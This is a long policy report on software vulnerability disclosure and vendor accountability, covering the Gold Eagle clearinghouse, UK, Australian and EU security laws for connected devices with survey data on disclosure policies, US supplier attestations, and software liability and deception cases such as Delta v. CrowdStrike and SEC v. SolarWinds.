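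The US government's response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and the White House launched it on July 14. Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, an online system that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates, decides which flaws are most urgent and passes them to whoever can fix them. It also tries to stop researchers from scanning the same software twice.

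The White House (2026) promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports, but gave no numbers. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought such promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first. The technology industry had already started two similar programs for open-source software, Akrites and Athena.

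SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary and that the initiative doesn't order companies to fix anything. It may help a willing but overloaded vendor by sending it one good report instead of 20 poor ones. But a vendor that doesn't want to act can ignore a government report as easily as a private one, unless somebody also sets a date for publishing the flaw.

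The program's legal basis was also uncertain. Companies that share information about flaws rely on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits, and when Gold Eagle launched, Congress had renewed that law only until September 30, 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, advised companies to look for other protection, such as contract terms, in case the law lapsed.

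The same briefing warns that discoveries may outpace the capacity to fix them, and quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, calling in August for "ruthless prioritization". Such prioritization is hard to reconcile with a single 90-day deadline for every flaw. A vendor that fixes its ten most dangerous flaws in a week and leaves 50 minor ones for six months may protect its customers better than one that fixes all 60 on day 89, but it would miss 50 deadlines. Finders could give vendors less time for severe flaws and more for minor ones. Project Zero already allows only seven days for flaws under attack.

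Two days after the Gold Eagle launch, CISA and the National Security Agency, together with agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, published advice for vendors on handling vulnerability reports. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, vendors are advised to publish policies explaining how researchers can test products, submit reports and track them. The CISA pledge included much the same request in 2024, and some laws now require such policies. A clear policy makes it easier for researchers to reach a vendor, but the vendor still needs enough engineers to fix the flaws they report.

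## What changed when voluntary codes became conditions of sale?

Laws have done more than voluntary codes to get makers of internet-connected devices to publish policies for receiving reports of security flaws. In the year a UK security law took effect, the share of manufacturers with such a policy rose from 24% to 36%, much faster than before. There is little evidence that they now fix flaws sooner. The United States required each federal software supplier to sign a security statement as a condition of sale, but withdrew the requirement before anyone had shown whether it worked.

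Consumer devices provide the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a pledge. The UK first recommended certain practices and later required them, and an outside group counted every year how many manufacturers followed one particular practice.

### Few takers for the voluntary codes

The case for regulating cameras, doorbells and baby monitors is based partly on an attack in October 2016. Malicious software called Mirai took over devices by trying a list of common factory-set passwords. Attackers then used about 100,000 of them to flood Dyn, a company that directs browsers to websites, and Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went offline. DCMS, then the British department for digital policy, assessed a planned law on such devices in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), which cites an estimate that the attack cost the devices' owners $115,308 in electricity and bandwidth.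 That is little more than a dollar per device, so the owners had almost no reason to pay extra for a safer one.

In October 2018 the UK published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for manufacturers. It prioritized three: no default passwords, a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and regular software updates. Manufacturers could publicly pledge to follow the code, but by 2021 only three had done so, according to DCMS. It estimated that its law would affect 170 manufacturers. DCMS concluded that security had not significantly improved and didn't expect many more companies to join.

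A company can follow a code without signing it, so product tests are a better guide to compliance than signatures. DCMS cited checks by the consumer group Which? on 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021. About 10% still had default passwords, so most manufacturers had already fixed that problem or never had it. But only four products came with clear information on how long the maker would supply security updates. There were no comparable tests from before the code, so we can't tell whether it affected either figure.

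The minister responsible, Matt Warman, described uptake more favorably in July 2020. The Conversation's *Are your devices spying on you?* quotes him as describing "widespread adoption of the guidelines", though he added that change had been too slow. Few manufacturers had committed to the code, but several governments and standards bodies around the world had copied it, and he may have been thinking of them.

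By then the government had decided to legislate. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020), published 15 months after the final code, reported a "clear consensus" for regulation among those consulted, although some respondents opposed the government's plan for a compulsory security label.

Australia launched a similar voluntary code in September 2020 and gave up on it even faster. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory security standards and industry-led voluntary cyber security labelling scheme* (2023) called the code "ineffective", based on research with manufacturers that the department had finished in March 2021. Large manufacturers told officials that voluntary principles had little influence on their business decisions. Some had not consistently adopted even cheap, high-priority measures. Officials struggled to get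 makers of the cheapest devices to talk to them.

Industry groups objected that the code had not had enough time. Six months is indeed too short to redesign a product, but it is long enough to put a contact address for security researchers on a website, and results in Britain were no better over a longer period.

### What the UK made compulsory

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and its security requirements took effect on April 29, 2024. They cover the same three subjects as the code's priorities. Manufacturers can't use universal or easily guessed passwords. They have to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when people who report them will get an acknowledgment and progress updates. They also have to state how long, at minimum, a product will receive security updates.

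Each product needs a statement of compliance, and importers and retailers have duties too. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for every day the breach continues.

The law is narrower than the code. Under the code, manufacturers were supposed to act on reports in a timely manner and keep their software updated. The law requires them to publish their response times and support period, but doesn't set how quickly they must respond or how long they must provide updates. A company that promises one year of updates can comply. The law is much easier to enforce than the code would have been, because an inspector can check most of it from a website, but it leaves out much of what protects customers.

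Australia's rules are close to the British ones and apply to devices made on or after March 4, 2026. They exclude computers, tablets and smartphones.

### Did more manufacturers publish a policy?

The consultancy Copper Horse has surveyed makers of internet-connected devices every year since 2018 for the Internet of Things (IoT) Security Foundation, an industry body. Its researchers take manufacturers from the bestseller lists of large retailers around the world, then check each company's website for a vulnerability disclosure policy. An email address alone doesn't count. The series below comes from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

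| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The UK law took effect between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and the share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy rose by 11.6 points. But the share had dipped in 2023, so that rise may overstate the law's effect. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*, explain that the sample grew in 2023 from 332 manufacturers to 446, and the newcomers were less likely to have a policy. The share rose by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by 4.2 points a year from 2022 to 2024, so a comparison that leaves out 2023 shows no effect from the law.

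That conclusion would be wrong, or at least too harsh, because the 2022 and 2024 samples are so different. The 2023 and 2024 samples are nearly the same size and contain mostly the same companies. If the larger group had kept improving at the old rate, it would have reached about 28% in 2024. It reached nearly 36%, and the law or something else accounts for the difference of about seven points.

The kind of policy manufacturers published is better evidence. UK law requires a policy to include how quickly the company will respond, and Copper Horse also records whether each policy does.

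| Manufacturers with | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that gives response times | 42 | 97 | 136 |
| A policy that doesn't | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| No policy | 339 | 295 | 292 |

The number of manufacturers with a policy rose by 56 in the first year, and 55 of those were in the group that gives response times. The number with a weaker policy hardly changed, though a general improvement in security culture would probably have increased it too. As with the targeted chemicals in the EPA's 33/50 program, the change was concentrated where the rule applied. Some of the new policies cite the UK law.

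Retailers are a rough comparison group. Copper Horse counted how many of the most popular connected products in several large shops came from manufacturers with a policy.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| EU | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In the year the law began, the UK figure rose by 17 points, compared with five in the EU and seven in the US, which gives an apparent effect of 10 to 12 points. But the samples are small. The UK figure for 2023 is based on 41 entries, and one popular manufacturer can appear in several shops.

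The US figure rose by 32 points the next year without a comparable federal law, which seems to contradict this, but much of the rise may come from a change in method. In 2025 Copper Horse capped its sample at 15 manufacturers per retailer. It had looked at 29 at Walmart the year before, so the cap removed many of the less popular ones. The share of Walmart's sampled manufacturers with a policy rose from 28% to 73%, but their number rose only from eight to 11. Four UK retailers are easier to compare because they had 15 entries in both years. Their combined share rose from 73% to 90%.

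The UK law may also have caused some of the American and European improvement, since a manufacturer that sells in London and Chicago needs only one web page. If so, the comparison between countries understates the law's effect.

The UK law may not explain all of the change, because the EU was also finishing a broader law, which it adopted in October 2024. A company that expected to need a policy for Europe might have published one early. The surveys can't separate the effects of the two laws, but both are legal requirements rather than voluntary codes.

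Buyers can have a similar effect without a law. Copper Horse also tracks 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, which the UK's consumer law doesn't cover, and 44 of them (92%) had a policy in both 2024 and 2025. Corporate customers often ask suppliers about security and can refuse to buy, while consumers rarely ask.

Even after the law, 59% of the manufacturers in the 2025 survey had no policy. The sample is global and includes companies that don't sell in the UK, so this figure doesn't measure how many companies break UK law. New companies are part of the problem, since only 16 of the 68 manufacturers added to the list in 2025 had a policy. Panesar and colleagues expected faster growth given the amount of new regulation. They project that at the current pace, every manufacturer will have a policy in about 2040.

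### Compliance on paper and in the shops

Companies' own accounts of compliance were too favorable. Researchers working for the UK's technology department, DSIT, tried to survey 394 manufacturers in the months before the law took effect (*Cyber security of consumer IoT*, 2024). Only 33 took part, and some of the others feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. Of the 33, 58% said they already published a way to report flaws for all their products. When the researchers checked the websites of 70 companies, they found evidence of this for only 24, or 34%.

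Compliance with the rule on update periods seems to have changed the most, even though manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that this rule was the hardest to meet. Before the law, only 1.6% of the products in the Which? tests came with clear information about update periods. Within days of the law taking effect, Which? reported in *How long will your smart tech last?* that it had found no policy and received no answer for 29 of 128 brands (23%), which suggests that most of the rest had one. The first check counted products and the second counted brands, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Some of the brands promised only a year of support.

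Many unbranded goods appeared to break the law when it took effect. For *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, Which? checked 282 listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells in the law's first two days and judged that 248 (88%) broke the rule on update periods, including all 82 on Temu. Many of the products had no brand, and so no company website on which to publish the information. The government had rejected a Which? proposal to treat online marketplaces as distributors, which would have made them responsible for what they list. Two days is a short time to judge a law, and Temu later said it would require sellers to prove compliance. In 2025, though, Amazon still had the lowest share of manufacturers with a policy among the UK retailers that Copper Horse checked.

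Little evidence suggests that fines caused the improvement. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the device law, but none of its published actions from October 2025 to March 2026 involves a connected device. That list covers only six months, and the regulator may also have settled cases by private warning. Many manufacturers had acted by the first survey after the law began. The possibility of a large fine may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted a clear rule instead of 13 guidelines.

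### A policy is not a fix

The surveys measure whether a company has published a policy, not how fast it repairs its products. The few figures on responses are discouraging. HackerOne, which handles flaw reports for manufacturers, publishes how often its clients meet its recommended response times. During the 2025 survey, the exercise-bike maker Peloton met them 11% of the time. Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have adopted its policy because of the UK law, met them 33% of the time. Panesar and colleagues picked out these two companies and give no figures from before the law, so the percentages don't show a trend. Some of the reports may also have concerned hardware faults that take a long time to investigate.

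Other policies had not been maintained. Tefal's product manuals still gave a web address for its policy, but the page no longer existed. Tile, which makes tracking devices, had a security contact file that had expired almost three years earlier. Many new policies were in the legal section of a website or could be found only through a search engine, which suggests that companies wrote them for regulators rather than researchers.

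A disclosure policy can still help researchers reach a manufacturer, but a manufacturer that answers promptly and then does nothing may comply with the UK law. Project Zero's 90-day deadline pressures vendors to fix the flaw, and the UK law has no similar deadline.

### The EU goes further

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. It leaves out products that have their own safety laws, such as cars and medical devices, and covers online services only where a product depends on them. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must assess each product's risks, ship it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but riskier types, such as firewalls, may need an outside assessor.

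Comparing the act with the CISA pledge and the UK law shows how much more a manufacturer has to do.

| | CISA pledge | UK device law | EU act from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default passwords | Measurable progress in reducing them | Banned | Secure settings by default |
| Reports of flaws | Publish a policy | Publish a contact and response times | Have a policy, follow it and fix flaws without delay |
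| Security updates | Measurable progress in getting customers to install them | State how long they will last | Provide them free, normally for five years or more |
| Maximum fine | None | £10 million or 4% of turnover | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

Regulators will also be able to order a product off the EU market. For a company that sells mostly in Europe, that could cost far more than the fine.

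One part of the act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go through one online platform to ENISA and the national response teams of the countries where the product is sold.

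The early-warning duty would probably have changed little in the MOVEit case, because Progress published its patch the day after it identified the flaw, about when the warning would have been due. The duty should matter more when a vendor would otherwise keep quiet about attacks it knows of, as the CISA pledge allowed.

It is too early to tell whether the reporting duty works. The duty began on September 11, and Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform was running by September 14. ENISA doesn't seem to have published how many reports it has received, and the act gives it until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends. A count would be as hard to interpret as CVE counts, since it would partly measure manufacturers' honesty.

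The technical standards may also weaken the act. Panesar and colleagues found that a draft standard on handling security flaws would let a manufacturer receive reports at its ordinary customer-service address. In their experience, this has been "disastrous" for researchers, because their reports reach staff who don't understand them. They also thought the draft was written more for compliance testing than for practical use. Copper Horse advises companies on device security, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the specific clauses it criticizes.

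### America asks its suppliers to sign

The United States used its purchasing power instead. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program that many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed agencies to buy software only from companies that develop it securely. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to get a signed statement from each supplier that it did so.

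CISA published the standard form in March 2024. The chief executive or an authorized deputy had to confirm, among other things, that the company protected the systems it used to build its software, checked the code for flaws and ran a program for receiving reports of them. A company that couldn't confirm everything could submit a plan to close the gaps. Agencies were to collect forms for critical software by June 2024 and for all other software covered by the requirement by September.

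An attestation has more force than a pledge because a contract depends on it, and a knowingly false one can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. But agencies mostly took the supplier's word. Executive Order 14144, which Biden signed in his last week in office in January 2025, would have required suppliers to send CISA supporting evidence, and CISA would have checked a sample. The government would have published the results with the suppliers' names and could have referred failed attestations to the Justice Department.

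President Trump's Executive Order 14306 deleted these checks in June 2025, before they had started. The White House criticized them as burdensome paperwork that put compliance ahead of real security. In January 2026 the budget office also withdrew the general requirement for attestations. Agencies can still ask for the form, but each decides what evidence it needs.

No public study seems to have measured whether the form changed suppliers' practices. Such a study would be difficult because suppliers submitted the forms to agencies or a government database, and the requirement lasted less than two years from the first collection deadline. The best available evidence is unfavorable. In his January 2025 order, Biden said that some federal suppliers had committed to security practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed, and this was the government's reason for wanting to check compliance.

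The form also makes it harder to judge the effect of the CISA pledge, which opened two months later, because both called for a way to receive reports of flaws. A signer that sells to the government and published a policy for receiving such reports in the summer of 2024 may have done so only because of the form.

### Are mandates worth the trouble?

The cost of the basic device rules looks small, although cost is manufacturers' most common complaint. Australia's Department of Home Affairs expected its version to cost industry A$7.8 million in the first year and A$4.6 million a year after that, in a market worth A$2.5 billion. DCMS put the British cost at £212 million over ten years and the benefits at £7 billion, but it calculated the benefits by assuming that the law would halve cybercrime involving these devices, and nobody knew whether it would. If the benefits are proportional to the reduction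 in cybercrime, a reduction of only about 1.5% would cover the cost.

These estimates don't apply to the EU's act, which requires far more engineering. DCMS also left out some indirect costs, such as products that disappear from the market. British manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the rules were mostly simple but that proving compliance was not. They were unsure which Bluetooth products the law covered and what the compliance statement should look like, and two-thirds of those who answered had taken legal advice.

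Companies worried most that they might have to scrap stock already in warehouses, because the British law applied to anything offered for sale after the start date. Australia avoided this problem by applying its rules only to devices made after the start date, but shops there can keep selling older, less secure stock for a while.

Small companies have fewer people to do the paperwork, and volunteers who give software away may have none. The EU act exempts open-source software that nobody sells commercially. "Stewards", the organizations that support open-source projects used in commercial products, have lighter duties and can't be fined. The smallest manufacturers can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. A flaw in a volunteer's code is still just as useful to an attacker, so the act makes the manufacturer that builds the code into a product responsible for checking it and for reporting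 flaws to the project.

A law can also hurt honest companies if their competitors ignore it. A brand that pays for five years of updates competes with unbranded cameras that averaged £15.50 on Temu when Which? checked. Making the marketplace responsible would remedy this, but the UK declined to do so.

The box-ticking criticism has the most evidence behind it, including the expired contact files and the policies that are hard to find on legal pages. But the voluntary codes produced fewer policies, and no better ones. The share of policies that give response times rose from 39% to 68% in the two years after the 2023 survey. A rule can also require more than a document. The UK, for example, banned default passwords, and anyone can test compliance by buying two devices and comparing their passwords.

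The UK still uses voluntary codes. In May 2025 it published one for software vendors, described in Slaughter and May's *Cyber update new software security code of practice*, and in April 2026 techUK's *Government responses to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) reported that the government had proposed another for business devices. Businesses can demand evidence before they buy, so a code is more likely to work with them than it was with consumers buying products such as doorbells.

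## Can vendors be held liable for insecure software or broken promises?

US vendors rarely have to pay for the losses that insecure software causes, because their contracts exclude most claims and courts seldom award damages when the only harm is financial. It is easier to sue over a false statement about security, but the statement has to be specific enough to be false, and most of the CISA pledge is too vague for that. New EU rules, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, will help individuals sue over defective software but won't help businesses.

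### Why US claims over bad code usually fail

A customer's first obstacle is the contract, because vendors sell software "as is" and disclaim all liability in terms that customers have to accept, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains. Makers of physical goods once relied on similar disclaimers, but courts stopped enforcing them. Courts have not made the same change for software. Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, describes an early step toward modern product liability, in which New York's highest court held Buick liable for a faulty wheel that another firm had supplied.

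A disclaimer doesn't bind people who never accepted it, such as those whose records were on someone else's MOVEit server. They can turn to tort law, which covers wrongful harm even without a contract. But according to *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025), US tort law generally doesn't make developers pay for economic injuries from bad code. A driver hurt in a crash caused by a software bug can sue over the injury, but a factory shut down for a day by a similar bug usually can't recover its lost sales in tort. Courts apply this *economic loss rule* partly because one error can cost thousands of strangers money, and partly because businesses can divide such risks in their contracts.

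*Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* describes two more obstacles. A claimant alleging a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult with complex software. And a criminal usually does the immediate damage, so the vendor can argue that the criminal caused the loss.

In 2024, Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress Software had so far avoided liability for its customers' MOVEit losses, but that a class action for negligence and breach of contract was pending. The company planned to claim the full $15 million of its cyber-insurance policy. Insurance pays victims who might otherwise get nothing, but unless insurers charge careless vendors more, it also weakens the incentive to write secure software that liability is meant to create.

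### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at over $500 million. Because no attacker was involved, CrowdStrike can't blame a criminal, which makes the case a good test of the other obstacles to liability.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike, alleging a more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that Delta had alleged that testing CrowdStrike's update on a single computer would have exposed the error. The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim, because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates, and a narrowed fraud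 claim. She was deciding only whether Delta could win if its allegations were true. Delta had already withdrawn its product-liability claim.

The contract could still restrict how much Delta can recover. It limits each side's liability and excludes indirect losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, and Delta's general arguments for going beyond those limits did not persuade the judge. In a letter described in Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer had put its liability below $10 million, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Gross negligence matters here because courts often refuse to let a contract excuse it.

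CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still exchanging evidence when it filed its accounts for the quarter ending in April 2026. Most of the other suits over the outage had failed by then or failed soon afterward.

| Who sued | Main claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Gross negligence, trespass, fraud | Judge allowed part of the suit; no trial yet |
| Airline passengers | Negligence, public nuisance | Judge dismissed it in June 2025; appeals court agreed in May 2026 |
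| Investors | Misleading statements | Judge dismissed it in January 2026; no appeal |
| Shareholders suing executives on the company's behalf | Breach of duty and others | Courts dismissed seven suits in March and April 2026; shareholders had withdrawn another |

The passengers lost *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2025) because the judge ruled that a federal law specific to airlines, the Airline Deregulation Act, blocked their claims, as it would have if they had sued the airlines directly. He dismissed the suit partly because he expected liability to change vendors' behavior. According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, he reasoned that state liability would give security vendors "an incentive to change their practices and services for airlines specifically" and probably to charge airlines more.

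The outage was expensive for CrowdStrike even though it won most of these suits. Its quarterly report and *Commitments and Contingencies* together show about $196 million in expenses, after insurance, by the end of April 2026. That total includes the cost of lawsuits and of responding to government inquiries, which are partly about how the company counts its revenue. CrowdStrike also offered some customers settlements, which it described as immaterial and expected its insurers to cover entirely.

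### What reformers propose

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for "shifting liability for software products and services to promote secure development practices" (quoted in Federalist Society, *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, 2023). The strategy proposed a law to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that developed their products securely would get a safe harbor from liability.

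Such a law has to define which failures make a vendor liable. Nobody can write a large program without flaws, so liability for every flaw would punish careful and careless vendors alike. But a general duty to be "reasonable" would leave courts to settle the standard one expensive case at a time. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveys how 123 articles approached such choices, starting with which failures should create liability.

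Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposes a minimum standard that lists specific errors no product should contain. SQL injection and passwords written into the code are natural candidates. A vendor that shipped a product with one of these errors would be liable however careful its engineers had been. For less obvious flaws, a court would ask whether the product was defective, but a vendor that had followed robust coding practices would not be liable.

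The floor applies to the product because anyone can test a product for a known error, but nobody can prove that a product has no unknown flaws, so the safe harbor applies to the vendor's process. Dempsey found no existing framework for secure development definite enough to use as it stood, but he thought the necessary pieces were available.

The safe harbor is riskier than the floor. Studies of Responsible Care found no detectable effect when outside auditors began checking chemical companies' management systems, and a safe harbor could similarly give legal protection to vendors with good paperwork but insecure software. The floor limits this risk because vendors would still be liable for the errors on its list.

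Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky prefer to base vendor liability on product-liability law rather than negligence. A defect case depends on what the company sold rather than how it behaved, which outsiders can rarely see. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) summarizes their view that this approach would give vendors better incentives and help close the knowledge gap between vendors and outsiders. This approach would still need an exception to the economic loss rule, or most victims of a breach would get nothing.

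Many liability proposals would also not cover the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty update. Musser notes that the dominant model covers flaws that hackers exploit but not other software flaws. Under that model, an airline grounded by ransomware could sue the vendor whose flaw let the attackers in, but an airline that lost the same amount because of a bad update could not sue.

The main objections to liability concern innovation, open-source software and the cost of lawsuits. Evidence from medicine suggests the first two deserve attention. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. The suppliers earned little from these sales and faced enormous claims, so some stopped selling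 to implant makers. Volunteers who give away code earn even less from it, so they would have more reason to stop if they could be held liable.

A law could exempt volunteers from liability and hold companies responsible for the volunteers' code they build into products. In Lawfare's *Security by Design* series, one paper argues against a complete exemption for open-source software, while another rejects tort liability altogether and would have vendors disclose how they develop their software.

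*Standards for Software Liability* presents the floor partly as a way to keep litigation cheap. If a product contained a listed error, lawyers wouldn't need to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. They would still have to argue about whether the error caused the loss and how large the loss was.

Congress had not passed a liability law when Biden left office in January 2025. The Trump administration has since moved away from liability, dropping even the general attestation requirement for federal suppliers.

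### The EU makes software a product

The EU updated its 1985 product-liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, including software that runs online. The maker is liable if a defect causes harm, even if nobody was careless. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

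Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property that they don't use only for work. They can also recover for lost or corrupted data, but only if they don't use the data for work at all. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money it loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

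The directive would treat some typical losses very differently.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An attacker uses a flaw in a heating controller and starts a house fire | Yes, for injuries and damage to the home |
| A flaw in a home storage device lets an attacker wipe a family's photos | Yes, for the lost data |
| Thieves copy a person's records from a server like MOVEit | Usually not, unless the theft causes medically recognized psychological harm |
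| A bad update grounds an airline's flights | No, because the airline is a business and lost only money |

For losses it covers, the directive removes two of the obstacles that claims face in the US. Vendors can't use a contract to exclude liability to an injured person, and they stay fully liable even if a criminal exploited the defect. They can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that would have kept a product safe.

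Claimants still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

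This gives vendors another reason to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, since breaking its security rules could help a victim win in court. Breaking a pledge would not trigger the same presumption, because pledges are not mandatory.

The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for that product, and the Cyber Resilience Act similarly makes the manufacturer responsible for checking the code.

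Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and some of the 27 will probably be late. In September 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against nearly all of them for missing deadlines on other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Eighteen countries were late on one set of electricity rules. A person in a late country generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company and has to rely on the older law until that country passes its own version.

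### When a statement about security is false

A regulator can win a deception case by proving that a company misled people about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove a defect, as a victim of bad code does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought deception cases against technology companies for more than two decades. A company can break the law by making a false claim about its security even if it had no duty to say anything.

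In 2017 the FTC alleged that D-Link, which makes routers and internet-connected cameras, advertised its products as secure while leaving in well-known flaws, including a fixed password in camera software and a command injection flaw. A judge dismissed the claim that the weak security was itself an unfair practice, because the FTC had not identified anyone who had been harmed, but he let several deception claims continue. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a software security program and have outsiders assess it every two years for a decade.

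The video-call company Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which should mean that only the participants can see or hear a call. The FTC said Zoom held keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. In a 2020 settlement with the agency, Zoom promised to improve its security but paid nothing, and two of the five commissioners objected.

The FTC often can't fine a company for a first deception, so it relies mainly on orders that carry fines for later violations. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out one such order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, as too vague, because it required a "reasonable" security program without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing.

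Securities law protects investors rather than customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Attackers had used the company's software to breach federal agencies, in an attack discovered in 2020. The company's website had a "Security Statement" that described strong password rules and tight limits on access. The SEC cited internal messages describing serious weaknesses in both.

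In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about the Security Statement continue. He dismissed claims about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, ruling that their general praise of its security was "puffery", sales talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid a penalty. No court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud, but the ruling is still a useful guide to which statements a court might treat as fraudulent.

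Cases under the False Claims Act have recovered more money. The law applies when someone knowingly makes a false claim for government payment, and the penalty can be three times the government's loss. Whistleblowers can bring a case themselves and keep a share of the money recovered.

Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million in 2019 over video surveillance software sold to federal and state agencies. A whistleblower had reported serious flaws in the software more than a decade earlier. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million in 2025 over claims that it had misrepresented the security of its software. The government argued that Illumina's statements were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Illumina denied the allegations.

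These cases avoid the main problems of a defect claim, because the government doesn't need to trace a loss to an attack. But Cisco paid the equivalent of less than two hours of its sales that year. The false statement also has to matter to the government's decision to pay, so a company has a good defense if officials knew about the problem and kept buying. The budget office also reduced the number of signed statements that could be false when it stopped requiring attestations from every supplier.

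### Could a signer be sued for breaking the CISA pledge?

Voluntary pledges can have legal consequences. The Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield agreements between the United States and the EU let American companies choose whether to promise certain protections for Europeans' data. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that made false claims about these programs. Many had let their membership lapse but still advertised it, which was easy to prove.

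The CISA pledge would be much harder to use against a vendor. Signers promised only "a good-faith effort to work towards" each goal, so a company that tried and failed kept its promise. Even a company that did nothing could say it had considered its options and prioritized other work. To show the promise was false, a regulator would probably need internal evidence that the company never meant to try.

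What signers say about their progress is a better target. The table gives examples of statements with very different legal risks.

| Statement | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| "We will make a good-faith effort to increase the use of multi-factor authentication" | Internal messages showing that the company never intended to try |
| "We take our customers' security seriously" | Almost nothing, because it is puffery |
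| "Every CVE record we publish has a CWE label" | A record without one |
| "We have removed default passwords from all our products" | A new product that still has one |
| "We have signed the pledge" | The company's absence from CISA's list |

A false statement alone does not make a vendor liable, because it also has to matter to buyers. One missing label probably wouldn't, but a default password might. The pledge's most enforceable goal, a published disclosure policy, also creates a separate promise. If a signer promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy and then sues one, it could have to justify the lawsuit despite its published promise.

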